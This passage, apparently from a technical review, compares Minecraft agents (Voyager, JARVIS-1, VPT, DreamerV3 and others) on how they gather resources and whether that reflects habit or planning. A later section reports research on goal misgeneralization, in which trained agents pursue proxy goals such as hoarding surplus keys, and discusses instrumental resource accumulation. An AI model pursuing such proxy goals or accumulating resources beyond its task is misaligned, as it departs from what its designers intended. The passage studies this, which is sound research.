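| Voyager | 19 | 18 | 21 | 18 |

The library reduced the number of rounds Voyager needed by 22% to 47%. It mostly made Voyager faster, since Voyager succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts even without it. AutoGPT's success rate improved more, from none of 12 attempts to four, so the stored programs are useful to an agent that didn't write them. Although the tasks were new, Voyager had already obtained diamonds, gold ingots, redstone and buckets while exploring, so the library probably contained programs for much of the work.

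When Wang and colleagues removed the critic, the number of different items Voyager found fell by 73%, more than when they removed any other kind of feedback. They attribute this to the critic deciding when to move on and when to try again. Without it, the agent used four rounds on every task, including tasks it had finished in the first round. Part of the fall therefore reflects wasted rounds, and the experiment doesn't show how much the critic's advice improved the programs.

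### JARVIS-1's memory of successful plans

*JARVIS-1* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) keeps the basic arrangement of DEPS, which several of the same researchers had designed. The language model still writes the subgoals, but the controller is now STEVE-1, a version of VPT that follows short instructions such as "chop down trees". JARVIS-1 adds a memory of plans that worked. Each entry contains the task, the plan, and the agent's situation, including an image of the screen.

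To find a useful entry, the language model reasons backwards from the goal for a limited number of steps. For an enchanting table, it lists a book, diamonds and obsidian. JARVIS-1 then looks for stored tasks that match these subgoals and ranks them by how closely the stored scene resembles the current one. A neural network called CLIP turns each scene into a vector v, and the score is the dot product

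score = v(stored scene) · v(current scene).

The best-matching plan for each subgoal goes into the language model's prompt as an example. Since the match score depends on the scene, an agent in a savanna should tend to get plans that worked in a savanna.

The language model then writes a new plan and checks it before the agent acts. It goes through the steps in order, keeps a running count of the inventory, and looks for anything missing. This can catch mistakes that DEPS found only after a step failed, such as leaving out the crafting table. Mistakes are especially disruptive underground, because an agent that starts digging with too little wood has to climb back to the surface for more. If a step fails anyway, the model repairs the plan as in DEPS.

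JARVIS-1 fills its memory by practising. In each round, the language model picks tasks based on what the agent can do so far. It chooses from a pool that the researchers supplied, although the paper describes the agent as proposing its own tasks. Several copies of the agent attempt tasks at the same time and share one memory. They followed roughly the order of the tech tree, and after four passes the memory held 425 successful attempts.

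### Results on long tasks

Wang and colleagues tested JARVIS-1 on more than 200 tasks, running each at least 30 times, and reran DEPS under the same conditions. The table gives the average success rate for the five groups that make up the main tech tree.

| Task group | DEPS (%) | JARVIS-1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | 80.2 | 88.8 |
| Stone | 69.3 | 88.7 |
| Iron | 16.9 | 34.6 |
| Gold | 2.2 | 6.9 |
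| Diamond | 2.4 | 9.0 |

JARVIS-1's advantage over DEPS grows with the length of the task. JARVIS-1 usually needed two or three rounds of replanning to get a correct plan, while DEPS needed more than six. Some of this improvement may come from checking plans in advance or from using the screen image. Success rates for all the main items on the tech tree rose as the number of stored plans grew, which is better evidence that the memory helps. With the memory, ChatGPT also did almost as well as GPT-4 as the planner, whereas in DEPS, GPT-4 had been three times as successful on iron tasks.

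The paper's most prominent claim is that JARVIS-1 is five times as reliable as earlier agents at obtaining a diamond pickaxe. That figure seems to come from comparing JARVIS-1's 12.5% success rate after 60 minutes of play with VPT's 2.5% after 20 minutes. When both agents play for the same time, JARVIS-1 is about two and a half to four times as reliable, with success rates of 6.2% against VPT's 2.5% after 20 minutes and 12.5% against 3% after 60.

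JARVIS-1 also had a shortcut that VPT did not. The paper's main text describes a mouse-and-keyboard interface, but according to its appendix the environment carries out crafting and smelting commands directly. The paper is also inconsistent about the starting inventory, which is empty in the text but contains an iron axe in the table of tasks. An axe speeds up woodcutting but can't mine stone or ore, so it probably made little difference.

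The agents gathered differently in the extra 40 minutes. When JARVIS-1's pickaxe wore out, the agent made a new plan from its current inventory and crafted a replacement. VPT, after reward training for this task, tried to mine stone with the wrong tools or crafted things it didn't need. Wang and colleagues give no counts, so this is only an observation, but it fits with JARVIS-1 planning and VPT following habits that no longer suited the situation.

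### Storing failures as well

JARVIS-1 stores only its successes, so an agent that gets stuck the same way twice has no record of the first failure to consult. *MineEvolve* (2026) describes a system that also learns from failures. After each subgoal, it records whether the agent succeeded, how the inventory changed, the kind of failure, if any, and whether the agent was making progress. Successful steps become skills. When failures pile up or the agent gets stuck, the language model writes a "remedy" that describes the circumstances, the mistake and a repair. For example, if the agent keeps moving around near a tree without getting a log, the remedy is to clear the block in its way or take another route. A filter discards vague advice such as "be more careful".

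The MineEvolve paper compares its agent with JARVIS-1 and DEPS on 70 tasks, using STEVE-1 as the controller for all three. With GPT-5.5 as the planner, MineEvolve succeeded 54.9% of the time, JARVIS-1 44.0% and DEPS 31.7%. On the harder tasks, involving iron, redstone, diamonds and armour, the success rates were 40.2%, 25.1% and 11.9% respectively. When Qwen3.5-Plus was the planner on these harder tasks, remedies alone helped more than skills alone, and using both worked best.

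Practice on easier tasks helped the agent with diamond tasks. It succeeded in 16.4% of attempts at diamond tasks after practising only on lower tiers, 13.9% after practising only on diamond tasks, and 2.9% with an empty memory. The size of the gain is uncertain because an agent with an empty memory scored 9.0% on diamonds in another of the paper's experiments, which used a different protocol. *EvolvingBrain* (2026) also reports consistent gains from an evolving set of skills, with three language models on the VAB-Minecraft benchmark.

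Newer language models improved JARVIS-1's results surprisingly little. In the MineEvolve tests, it succeeded in 10.3% of attempts at diamond tasks with GPT-5.5 and between 8% and 9% with four other recent models, compared with 9.0% on a similar group of tasks in 2023. STEVE-1 is probably the limiting factor, because the frontier models that Su and colleagues tested, which could write some of their own routines, did much better at getting a diamond. Frontier models may also have less need for a purpose-built library. Faldor and colleagues report that the Gemini agents that killed the Ender Dragon wrote 42 helper functions for themselves, although the agents' general instructions did ask for reusable tools.

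### Is a stored skill a habit?

Voyager's stored skills resemble habits in that they run without fresh reasoning and were kept because they once worked. The critic works much like a reward. It approves a program based on its result and doesn't penalize the program for gathering too much.

However, GPT-4 wrote each program by reasoning about what a task required, and Voyager looks it up for a stated purpose. GPT-4 then receives the program along with the current inventory and decides whether to call it. The Treechop agent has no comparable step where it could check whether it already has enough wood.

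The printed programs have some features of both. The cobblestone program makes a pickaxe, and the iron-smelting program a furnace, only if the agent has none. In these respects they gather according to need, and the original reasoning still applies. But the amounts are fixed. The cobblestone program mines eight blocks whether the agent has none or 64, and whether the current task takes three or eleven. Other programs smelt five raw iron, mine ten blocks of deepslate or catch five fish. These numbers presumably come from the tasks for which GPT-4 first wrote the programs, even though it was told to write generic functions. Voyager's agent keeps its inventory when it dies, so it doesn't need to gather spares in case of death.

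Stored skills can also be like habits in that they work in the situation that produced them but fail in a slightly different one. One program for making planks searches the inventory for a log and mines one if it finds none. It then still chooses the type of plank from the original, empty search result, so as printed it would fail whenever the agent starts without a log. The agent probably had logs when the program passed the critic.

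The few programs examined here suggest that Voyager plans what to gather, but the amount may come from code written for an earlier task. Someone who knows the current task can predict that the agent will fetch cobblestone, but would need to read the code to predict that it will fetch eight. The excess is limited because the program ends and GPT-4 then checks the inventory again. Wang and colleagues didn't test what Voyager does when it already has plenty of the item a skill provides.

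JARVIS-1's memory is less like a habit, since the language model uses a stored plan only as an example and writes a new one for the current inventory. The main risk is that the model copies amounts from the example, as DEPS seems to have done when it planned for two cobblestone instead of three. MineEvolve's prompt discourages unnecessary gathering with the rule "Keep only necessary prerequisites for the target task". If its agent takes no more than it needs, that may be because of this instruction.

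## Curricula that send the agent after new items

Voyager's skill library stores programs for completing tasks. Its automatic curriculum, a separate call to GPT-4, proposes those tasks one at a time. Most of the tasks involve getting an item, so the wording of the curriculum's prompt explains a lot of what Voyager gathers.

### The curriculum's instructions

Wang and colleagues wrote the prompt as if it came from a player who wants to "discover as many diverse things as possible", complete a wide range of tasks, and be better at Minecraft than anyone else. GPT-4 has to act as the player's mentor, write down its reasoning, and then name a single task, such as mining, crafting, smelting or cooking a certain quantity of something, in a fixed format.

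The prompt also lists the agent's inventory, equipment, position, health and hunger, the time of day, the type of terrain, nearby creatures, the kinds of block within 32 blocks, and any chests the agent has seen. It includes the tasks the agent has completed and those that were too hard. GPT-3.5 adds background by writing five to ten questions about the game, such as how to make a wooden pickaxe, and answering them.

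For the first few tasks, GPT-4's prompt includes the agent's equipment, position and nearby blocks, but only part of the inventory: wood products, dirt, coal, the furnace and the basic tools. The prompt includes the full inventory after seven completed tasks, and health, hunger and the time of day after fifteen. This makes the agent more likely to begin with the tech tree, since GPT-4 can't respond to hunger that isn't in the prompt.

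Several rules then narrow the choice:

- **Difficulty.** The next task shouldn't be too hard, because the agent may lack the resources or skills for it.
- **Novelty.** The task should be new and interesting. The agent should look for rare resources and upgrade its tools with better materials.
- **Repetition.** The agent may repeat a task only if it needs more resources for a harder one.
- **Shelter.** GPT-4 must not propose building or digging a shelter, even at night, because the player wants to explore.
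- **Checking.** GPT-4 must avoid building, planting and trading tasks, because Voyager can't confirm them from the agent's status.

Under some housekeeping rules, GPT-4 should also tell the agent to put on better armour if it is carrying any, and to open chests it hasn't looked inside. It can also have the agent store items in a chest. In an example from the critic's prompt, the agent has to deposit "useless items" until it is using no more than 20 of its 36 inventory slots. It is still using 28, so the critic advises it to get rid of more, including a copper block, feathers and leather. Each of these would have counted as a discovery the first time the agent obtained it.

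### From a log to a shield

In the prompt's sample answer, the inventory is empty, so the task is to get a log. Slides from a UT Austin (2023) course on robot learning show other typical tasks. The table below lists them in an order that the game's recipes allow.

| Task | What it requires | What the agent gains |
|---|---|---|
| Get a log | Bare hands | Planks and sticks |
| Make a crafting table | Four planks | Tool recipes |
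| Make a wooden pickaxe | Three planks, two sticks | Access to stone |
| Make a stone sword | Two cobblestone, one stick | A better weapon |
| Make a furnace | Eight cobblestone | Ingots and cooked food |
| Make a shield | Six planks, one iron ingot | Protection |
| Hunt a cow | A cow | Beef, sometimes leather |
| Cook a steak | Beef, fuel, a furnace | Better food |
| Fight a zombie | A zombie | Usually rotten flesh |

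The first few tasks follow the tech tree, and each makes later ones possible. The shield needs iron, so the agent also has to make a stone pickaxe to mine it. A player heading straight for a diamond could skip most of the later tasks.

The curriculum can also suggest tasks that use what the agent already has. One sample inventory in the paper contains four raw iron, one coal, seven planks, a furnace, a crafting table and a stone pickaxe. An agent with these items can smelt the iron and make an iron pickaxe without gathering anything else, so those are sensible next tasks under the prompt's rules.

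The agent's surroundings also affect which items it goes after. Wang and colleagues wanted an agent in a desert to learn to collect sand and cactus before iron, and their records suggest that something like this happened. In its first run, Voyager crossed a desert and a bamboo jungle and obtained sand, sandstone, cactus, green dye (made by smelting cactus), bamboo and scaffolding. It made the scaffolding, a new item, even though it wasn't supposed to build anything. In its second run, it crossed snowy plains and obtained a snowball.

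### What Voyager collected

Voyager found an average of 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting. The paper lists every item from every run, and counting them gives these totals:

| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 63 | 58 | 67 | 63 |
| AutoGPT | 11 | 22 | 25 | 19 |
| Reflexion | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| ReAct | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The paper's claim that Voyager found 3.3 times as many items as earlier methods is based on AutoGPT, the best of them. As with the tool tiers, part of Voyager's lead comes from getting one manageable task at a time. Voyager also had a critic, which AutoGPT and ReAct lacked, and a skill library, which none of the three other methods had.

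The item list for AutoGPT's first run includes no tools, yet in the paper's tool-tier results all three AutoGPT runs reach iron, after an average of 135 rounds with a spread of 103. Three runs of at most 160 rounds can't produce that average and spread, so at least one run probably continued for longer.

The score counts kinds of item and ignores quantities. If Iₜ is the set of item types the agent obtains in round t, its score after 160 rounds is the size of the combined set:

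score = |I₁ ∪ I₂ ∪ … ∪ I₁₆₀|

A second oak log doesn't add to the count of distinct items, but an acacia log adds one, and the acacia planks made from it add another. An empty bucket and a bucket of water also count as separate items.

This goal leads the agent to gather very differently than it would for the diamond task. In its first run, Voyager obtained a full set of iron armour, an iron sword, pickaxe, axe and shovel, a bucket, shears and a shield. If it crafted all of these, it used 39 iron ingots, whereas a player who only wants a diamond needs three, for an iron pickaxe. Voyager found no diamonds in that run. It did in the third run, where its list includes a diamond sword but no diamond pickaxe. The pickaxe would have let it mine obsidian, but the sword takes two diamonds instead of three, and either one adds a single item to the score.

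### Random tasks, a fixed list and a copper sword

Wang and colleagues also tested Voyager with two other ways of choosing tasks. For the first, they listed 101 items that Voyager had previously obtained and picked each new task from the list at random. The number of items the agent discovered fell by 93%. A drop of that size from 63 would leave about four items, roughly what ReAct found.

The researchers' explanation is that some tasks are too hard out of order. An agent with an empty inventory might have to make a diamond sword, with only four attempts at writing the program before the next random task. GPT-4 could in principle have worked backwards from the sword to the first log, and its coding instructions told it to collect missing materials first, but that is a lot of steps to fit into one program. On four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a diamond pickaxe, GPT-4 first split the task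 into subgoals, and Voyager succeeded every time. So the curriculum did some of the work that a planner does in DEPS.

The 93% fall is therefore evidence that the order of tasks matters. It doesn't show that the instruction to seek novelty helps, since a random list of 101 items also sends the agent after many different things. Testing that instruction would have required a curriculum that proposed achievable tasks without asking for new ones.

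The other alternative was a fixed list of ten tasks leading to a diamond:

1. Mine three logs.
2. Craft a crafting table.
3. Craft a wooden pickaxe.
4. Mine eleven cobblestone.
5. Craft a stone pickaxe.
6. Craft a furnace.
7. Mine three iron ore.
8. Smelt the three iron ore.
9. Craft an iron pickaxe.
10. Mine a diamond.

The amounts exactly match the recipes, assuming the agent finds coal for the furnace. The agent also discovered fewer items with this curriculum than with the automatic one. Wang and colleagues point out that such a list takes expertise to write and can't adapt to the agent's situation. Both points are fair, but counting items favours the automatic curriculum, because a list of steps towards one diamond will score badly on variety. Comparing how many rounds the agent needed to reach a diamond with each curriculum would have been fairer.

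A good curriculum also needs a model that can write good code for its tasks. Voyager found less than a fifth as many items when GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4 for writing code, even though GPT-4 still proposed the tasks.

The automatic curriculum sometimes proposed impossible tasks, such as making a copper sword or a copper chestplate, neither of which existed in the game at the time. Copper was a reasonable guess, because GPT-4 had instructions to upgrade equipment with better materials, and swords came in wood, stone, iron, gold and diamond. The mistake is also some evidence that GPT-4 wasn't only repeating a guide, since an accurate one wouldn't have included a copper sword.

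### Novelty without a reward

Wang and colleagues describe the curriculum as a form of *novelty search* that takes place in the prompt. Novelty search comes from evolutionary computing, in which a program tests many candidate behaviours, keeps the best, and produces variations on them. Usually the best candidates are those that get closest to a goal. Novelty search instead keeps the ones that differ most from what earlier candidates did. A common measure of the novelty of a behaviour x is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours so far, μ₁ to μₖ:

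novelty(x) = (1/k) Σ distance(x, μᵢ)

Searching for novelty can help when pursuing a goal directly would leave an agent stuck. For example, a robot rewarded for approaching a maze's exit may stay in a dead end right next to it, because leaving would first take the robot further from the exit. A robot rewarded for novelty gains nothing by staying once it has explored the dead end, and may find the exit as it explores elsewhere.

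Voyager has a rough equivalent of each part. Its list of completed tasks serves as the record of earlier behaviour, and GPT-4 estimates what would be new from that list and the inventory. But Voyager doesn't calculate a novelty score to guide the agent, and nothing selects or adjusts GPT-4's weights according to how many items the agent finds. The researchers counted the items afterwards to compare methods.

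Novelty is an instruction in Voyager's prompt and a score in its results, but not a training signal, so it is misleading to say that Voyager gets a reward for new items. Wang and colleagues list "None" under rewards when they compare Voyager with other Minecraft agents. By contrast, some reinforcement learners receive a bonus for each new item, and training on it changes their weights.

Voyager does keep successful programs in its skill library, but its critic approves a program for completing its task, whether or not the item was new. GPT-4's earlier training presumably also shaped how it responds to a word like "diverse". But as with GITM, changing the prompt is enough to change what Voyager pursues.

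### Collecting as an end and as a means

Voyager gathers a great deal because its designers told it to find as many things as possible. It would pick up cactus and copper whether or not agents with other goals did the same, so its collecting is not evidence that agents with very different goals all tend to acquire resources.

Better evidence would come from an agent with a goal that doesn't include collecting items, such as reaching a distant coast or defending a village. If it gathered iron anyway, the iron would be a means to its goal. If it kept gathering iron long after it had enough for the task, that would be more worrying, though an observer would have to check whether it was keeping sensible spares.

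Still, much of what Voyager gathered was a means to something else. Once it had one iron ingot, further ingots added nothing to its score, so if it used 39 in the first run, 38 were useful only for making other things. Similarly, the prompt allows the agent to gather more of a familiar material only when a harder task needs it. Some tools both add to the score and help the agent gather other things. The first wooden pickaxe counts as a new item, but the agent would need one to mine stone even if pickaxes didn't count.

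Voyager shows instrumental gathering in the sense that GPT-4 gets materials in an order that serves later tasks. But the overall goal is still to collect items, so this shows only that GPT-4 can work out what an item requires. That GPT-4 would accumulate resources when it had a different goal is a much stronger claim.

The designers also supplied some of this reasoning, since the prompt explicitly asks for better tools. When Smyth and Suglia (2025) ran Voyager with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, in *VoyagerVision*, they added a rule that a crafting table should be one of the first goals because the agent can't make tools without one. They describe their changes as the minimum needed to get this version working. Even with this help, GPT-4o took 11 rounds on average to make a wooden pickaxe, compared with 6 for the original Voyager, and it made an iron pickaxe in two of three runs. The original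 prompts were written for GPT-4, which may explain some of the difference.

### Fighting and farming

Other agents have had goals that aren't mainly about materials. Liu, Li and colleagues argue in *ODYSSEY* that earlier work concentrated too much on the tech tree and treated the diamond as the ultimate challenge. They tested agents on fighting monsters, farming and cooking. Their own agent uses versions of Meta's Llama 3 that they trained on more than 390,000 questions and answers based on the Minecraft Wiki.

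In the combat tasks, the agent decides which weapons and armour it will need against a particular monster, gathers the materials, makes the equipment and fights. Using the smaller of its two models, with 8 billion parameters, the ODYSSEY agent beat a single zombie in all eight attempts, after an average of 8.8 minutes of gathering and crafting. Against three zombies at once, it won only one of eight attempts. Voyager, running on the small model GPT-4o-mini, beat one zombie in all three of its attempts and three zombies in two of three.

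The farming tasks also led the agent to gather materials not named in the goal. The table shows some results for the larger, 70-billion-parameter model. The times are averages over successful attempts.

| Task | Tool required | Successes (of 5) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect seeds | None | 5 | 1.4 |
| Hoe farmland | A hoe | 4 | 10.2 |
| Shear a sheep | Shears (two iron ingots) | 3 | 6.9 |
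| Collect water | A bucket (three iron ingots) | 5 | 9.3 |
| Milk a cow | A bucket (three iron ingots) | 2 | 8.6 |

Collecting seeds takes little more than a minute, while the tasks that require a tool take several times as long, which suggests that the agent usually had to make the tool first. An agent that has to collect milk or water, or shear a sheep, therefore needs iron. These tasks are better examples of instrumental gathering than Voyager's collection because the agent needs the iron to complete them but was never asked to collect it.

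But the language model may not have worked out that it needed the iron. ODYSSEY comes with 183 compound skills, each of which checks its own prerequisites. If the agent calls the skill for mining a diamond without an iron pickaxe, the program calls the skill for making one, and so on down the tech tree. As Liu and colleagues point out, this means the agent doesn't have to do that planning itself. The skills alone got a diamond within ten minutes in 92.5% of 120 attempts. In combat, the model still has to decide what equipment the goal requires, but the designers wrote much of the gathering that follows into the skills.

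When the agent could repeat a fight and revise its plan, it took less time to prepare and win. It might have learned which equipment it could do without, or found a quicker way to get the same things. Counts of the materials it gathered in each round would help distinguish these explanations.

Liu and colleagues also let the agent explore without a specific goal. They judged it by the distance it travelled, the recipes and achievements it unlocked, and the numbers of items it crafted and different items it obtained. These measures largely reward collecting, even though the project set out to move beyond gathering.

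### A builder in place of a collector

VoyagerVision is a closer comparison because it keeps Voyager's basic design but changes the goal. Smyth and Suglia replaced the instruction to discover diverse things with one to "build as many diverse things as possible". They removed the ban on building tasks and the advice to look for rare resources. They also gave screenshots from the agent's position to all three parts of the system (the curriculum, the programmer and the critic), since a list of nearby blocks isn't enough to tell whether a wall is straight. In the original Voyager, a person had to check the construction or break it into steps.

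The new prompt's sample answer is to build a pole of planks three blocks high. The agent's first task was to get one log, and it then chose its own tasks for up to 50 rounds. Over 12 runs, it built an average of 2.75 different structures per run and succeeded at 39% of its building tasks. The structures were simple, comparable to the poles, walls and staircases in a separate set of tests.

Smyth and Suglia report that the agent still gathered materials, but now mainly to build rather than for their own sake, for example by collecting wood for a structure. As one would expect of planned acquisition, a new goal in the prompt changed what the agent gathered without any retraining.

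The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the goal, because the researchers also changed the language model, the screenshots and several rules. They excluded the gathering tasks when they scored the building runs, so there is no count of how much wood the agent took beyond what its structures needed. One surplus came directly from the prompt, in which Smyth and Suglia required GPT-4o to make sure that the agent was carrying at least 16 blocks of dirt for scaffolding before any building task. Someone watching a video might mistake this for the agent's own foresight.

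## Gathering learned from reward: VPT, Dreamer and mixed systems

VoyagerVision's agent began gathering building materials as soon as its prompt asked for buildings. An agent trained on reward usually has no prompt to change, and what it gathers depends on which items its designers rewarded, how many of each, and what else it had to collect to get them. The best-known Minecraft agents of this kind are OpenAI's VPT (2022) and DreamerV3 (2023). Newer systems have scored higher, but both still show clearly how gathering can develop without a written plan.

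### How one reward strengthens many actions

Suppose an agent gets 1 point each for its first log, its first planks and its first crafting table. Reinforcement learning judges each action by its *return*, which is the reward for that action plus everything the agent earns afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. If rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount between 0 and 1, the return is

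Gₜ = rₜ + γ Gₜ₊₁.

The table shows a short episode with γ = 0.9.

| Action | Reward | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to a tree | 0 | 2.29 |
| Chop a log | 1 | 2.54 |
| Chop a second log | 0 | 1.71 |
| Make planks | 1 | 1.90 |
| Make a crafting table | 1 | 1.00 |

Walking to the tree earns no immediate reward, but its return is 2.29 because three rewards follow it. Collecting the second log also has a sizeable return, although one log is enough for a crafting table.

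To reduce waste like this, many training algorithms compare the return with the agent's usual return from the same situation, as estimated by a second network called the critic. Suppose the critic's estimate is 1.8 points once the agent has a log. Making planks immediately returns 1.90, which is above the estimate, so training makes that action more probable. Chopping a second log returns 1.71, which is below it, so that action becomes less probable. The agent can learn to stop at one log simply because a second one delays the later rewards.

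This calculation doesn't include the facts that planks come from logs and that a table requires planks. The network only has to distinguish situations, such as whether the agent has a log. However, researchers have found signs of planning inside some reward-trained networks.

Discounting does little to discourage an agent from gathering surplus resources when the discount factor is close to 1. Baker and colleagues used a factor of 0.999 per action for VPT, so spending 60 actions on an unnecessary log lowers the value of all later rewards by only about 6%.

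### VPT's imitation and rewards

An agent that acts randomly almost never gets a log, so it has almost no reward to learn from. Baker and colleagues therefore began with imitation. Paid players recorded about 2,000 hours of play, including their key presses and mouse movements. A network trained on these recordings learned to infer which keys a player had pressed at each moment from the video before and after it. The researchers used this network to label about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the web, then trained a policy to predict each player's next action from what had appeared on the screen so far.

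This policy chopped trees, hunted animals and took items from village chests without ever receiving a reward. Its gathering was a kind of habit copied from people who mostly had plans. It made an average of 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players.

Baker and colleagues next used reinforcement learning to train the model to obtain a diamond pickaxe, over about 1.4 million episodes of ten minutes each. They chose the rewards by working backwards from the pickaxe through the tech tree, much as DEPS does when it writes a plan. They also added rewards for some items they thought a human player would find useful.

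| Item | Quantity rewarded | Points each | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 8 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Planks | 20 | 1/20 | 1 |
| Stick | 16 | 1/16 | 1 |
| Crafting table | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cobblestone | 11 | 1/11 | 1 |
| Stone pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Furnace | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coal | 5 | 2/5 | 2 |
| Torch | 16 | 1/8 | 2 |
| Iron ore | 3 | 4/3 | 4 |
| Iron ingot | 3 | 4/3 | 4 |
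| Iron pickaxe | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Diamond | No limit | 8/3 | No limit |
| Diamond pickaxe | No limit | 8 | No limit |

The quantity caps give the agent a reason to stop gathering. It earns nothing for a twelfth cobblestone because the recipes require exactly eleven. The designers planned these quantities and built them into the rewards. They set no cap on diamonds because they wanted the agent to keep mining.

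The trained VPT agent got an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, diamonds in almost 20% and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same objective managed 57%, 15% and 12%. The JARVIS-1 paper gives the same 2.5% for 20 minutes of play, but VPT's episodes lasted only ten minutes.

An agent trained on reward alone, without the imitation stage, never learned to collect logs reliably, although it sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves. An agent could also lose skills it had learned by imitation during reward training. Baker and colleagues added a penalty for straying too far from the imitation policy, and without it the agent got no further than logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. They think the agent forgot how to make a pickaxe while it practised chopping, before it had received any reward for pickaxes. VPT's gathering order therefore comes from both human players and the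 rewards.

The rewards could also mislead the agent. Once it has a wooden pickaxe, it can earn the reward for cobblestone fastest by digging straight down, but this leaves behind the crafting table it needs to make a stone pickaxe. An agent that worked out its next requirement would take the table along, while one that learns from reward has to discover this by trying to dig both with and without it.

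The designers rewarded coal because it is useful as fuel, and torches because they light up caves and keep monsters from appearing. The agent rarely burned coal in its furnace or placed its torches, but it seems to have collected both anyway. Without coal and torches, the items in the table up to the iron pickaxe are worth at most 20 points, but the agent averaged about 25. Diamonds could account for some of the difference, but the agent found them in only about a fifth of episodes.

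The agent was therefore probably making torches for the points and leaving them in its inventory. This looks like habitual acquisition but isn't conclusive, because a planner whose goal was to earn points would have made the torches too. Reward didn't always lead to gathering, since the agent rarely collected the three spare logs that the designers offered points for. The logs were worth only three-eighths of a point in total, and the agent could presumably earn more by going underground sooner.

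### DreamerV3's learned model of the game

DreamerV3 learned to get diamonds without human recordings. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues gave it 1 point for the first of each of the twelve items in the MineRL contest, plus very small rewards and penalties for changes in health. *Nature* published a version of the work in 2025.

DreamerV3 learns with three networks:

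- **The world model** compresses what the agent observes into a short code. It learns to predict the next code and the reward from the agent's actions.
- **The critic** estimates how much reward will follow from each situation.
- **The actor** chooses the actions, which makes it the policy.

The actor and critic train mostly on imagined sequences generated by the world model. Each sequence lasts about 15 steps, or less than a second of play, and the critic estimates the rewards that would follow. A diamond may be thousands of steps away from the first log, so its value has to spread backwards through the critic's estimates over many rounds of training. The critic first assigns high value to situations just before a diamond, then to the situations leading to those, and eventually to having an iron pickaxe.

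Dreamer's method resembles planning because its world model predicts the consequences of actions. But the agent uses these predictions to train the actor, and during play it chooses actions "without lookahead planning". When it chops a tree, it doesn't search through future steps to check what the log is for. The actor responds to a compressed version of the current situation, including the inventory, so it can still learn to gather differently with three logs than with none.

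All ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one diamond during 100 million steps of training, which took nine days on a single GPU. At the end of training, they found a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes, compared with 0.01% in the GITM paper and 2% in the DEPS paper. DreamerV3's average score was 9.1 out of 12, while three other reinforcement learning algorithms scored between 5.1 and 7.1 and never found a diamond.

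The gap between VPT's 20% and DreamerV3's 0.4% is weak evidence about which method is better. VPT used human videos and far more computing power, while DreamerV3 had an easier interface and episodes three times as long.

### When keys outnumber chests

On the diamond task, habit and planning lead to much the same gathering. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, created situations in which the two lead to different behavior. They use the term *goal misgeneralization* for failures in which an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal.

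One experiment used a maze with keys and chests. The agent picked up a key by reaching it and used up one key to open each chest. Only opening chests earned a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

The agent had learned to pursue keys as a goal. It still navigated the maze and opened chests competently, but it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. At least half of those keys were useless, and fetching them delayed its reward.

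This can happen because a chest usually followed each key in training, so picking up a key had a high return even though the key itself earned nothing. When keys were scarce, the rules "take every key" and "take a key if there is a chest for it" worked equally well, so the agent earned no extra reward for learning the second. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn whichever rule is easier, especially if it brings success more often than the intended goal does.

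In training, keys were only a means to a reward, but the agent kept seeking them out of habit after they stopped being useful. Habitual acquisition can therefore include resources that were never rewarded themselves but regularly preceded a reward. Similarly, a Minecraft agent trained where iron was always scarce might keep collecting iron in a world full of it.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which looks for training methods that prevent such failures, uses a later version of the same environment. Some of its mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, and others have 10 keys and 3 chests. The paper compares a goal that values only chests with one that also values keys. The two goals usually lead to similar behaviour when there are few keys, except that the key-valuing agent has a reason to pick up keys earlier than necessary. With many keys, it has a reason to make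 long detours. Both agents would eventually open the chests, so counting opened chests could miss the difference. An observer would also need to measure the delay or count the surplus keys.

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other learned goals might also explain the behaviour in the original experiment, and their agents were simple networks playing small arcade-style games. In another of their experiments, a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure. A few training mazes with spare keys might similarly have taught the agent in the original experiment when to stop collecting them.

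### Training on many items

Another way to vary what an agent needs is to give it many different goals. In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) trained agents at OpenAI on a task they called Simon Says. The agent receives a code for one of 107 items, has five minutes to get that item, and earns 1 point if it succeeds. It then gets another target.

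The curriculum chooses targets by how quickly the agent's success rate is changing. It keeps two running averages of the success rate for each item. One average, p_fast, responds quickly to new results, while p_slow lags behind. The basic measure of progress is

progress = |p_fast − p_slow|.

Progress is about zero for items the agent always or never gets, and high for items it has just started to get. The curriculum adjusts progress to favour items with low success rates, then makes about 90% of its choices from the 20% of items with the highest adjusted progress. It serves a similar purpose to Voyager's automatic curriculum, but uses success statistics instead of GPT-4's judgement.

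The measure uses the size of the change, so a falling success rate also counts as progress. Kanitscheider and colleagues tried a version that counted only improvements, and its agent went through cycles of forgetting. For example, as the agent got better at collecting saplings, it spent more time on the surface. This improved its results on other surface items, so the curriculum included more of those, and the agent forgot how to get underground items. Counting declines as well brings items back into the curriculum when the agent starts to forget them.

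The agent also received a bonus for collecting any item on the list, whether or not it was the target. The bonus halved with each further copy, so the Nth copy was worth 0.5ᴺ. This helped the agent discover new items, but it could also distract it from its target. In the first version, the researchers multiplied this bonus by 0.05, so the first copy of an easy item was worth 0.025 points. If the agent has a 2% chance of getting a difficult target, trying for it is worth 0.02 points on average, which is less than the bonus for picking up a first flower or piece of gravel.

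Kanitscheider and colleagues therefore removed the bonus for any item the agent could already get on request in more than 10% of attempts. The table shows how many items each version learned to get at least 5% of the time.

| Training method | Items learned (of 107) |
|---|---|
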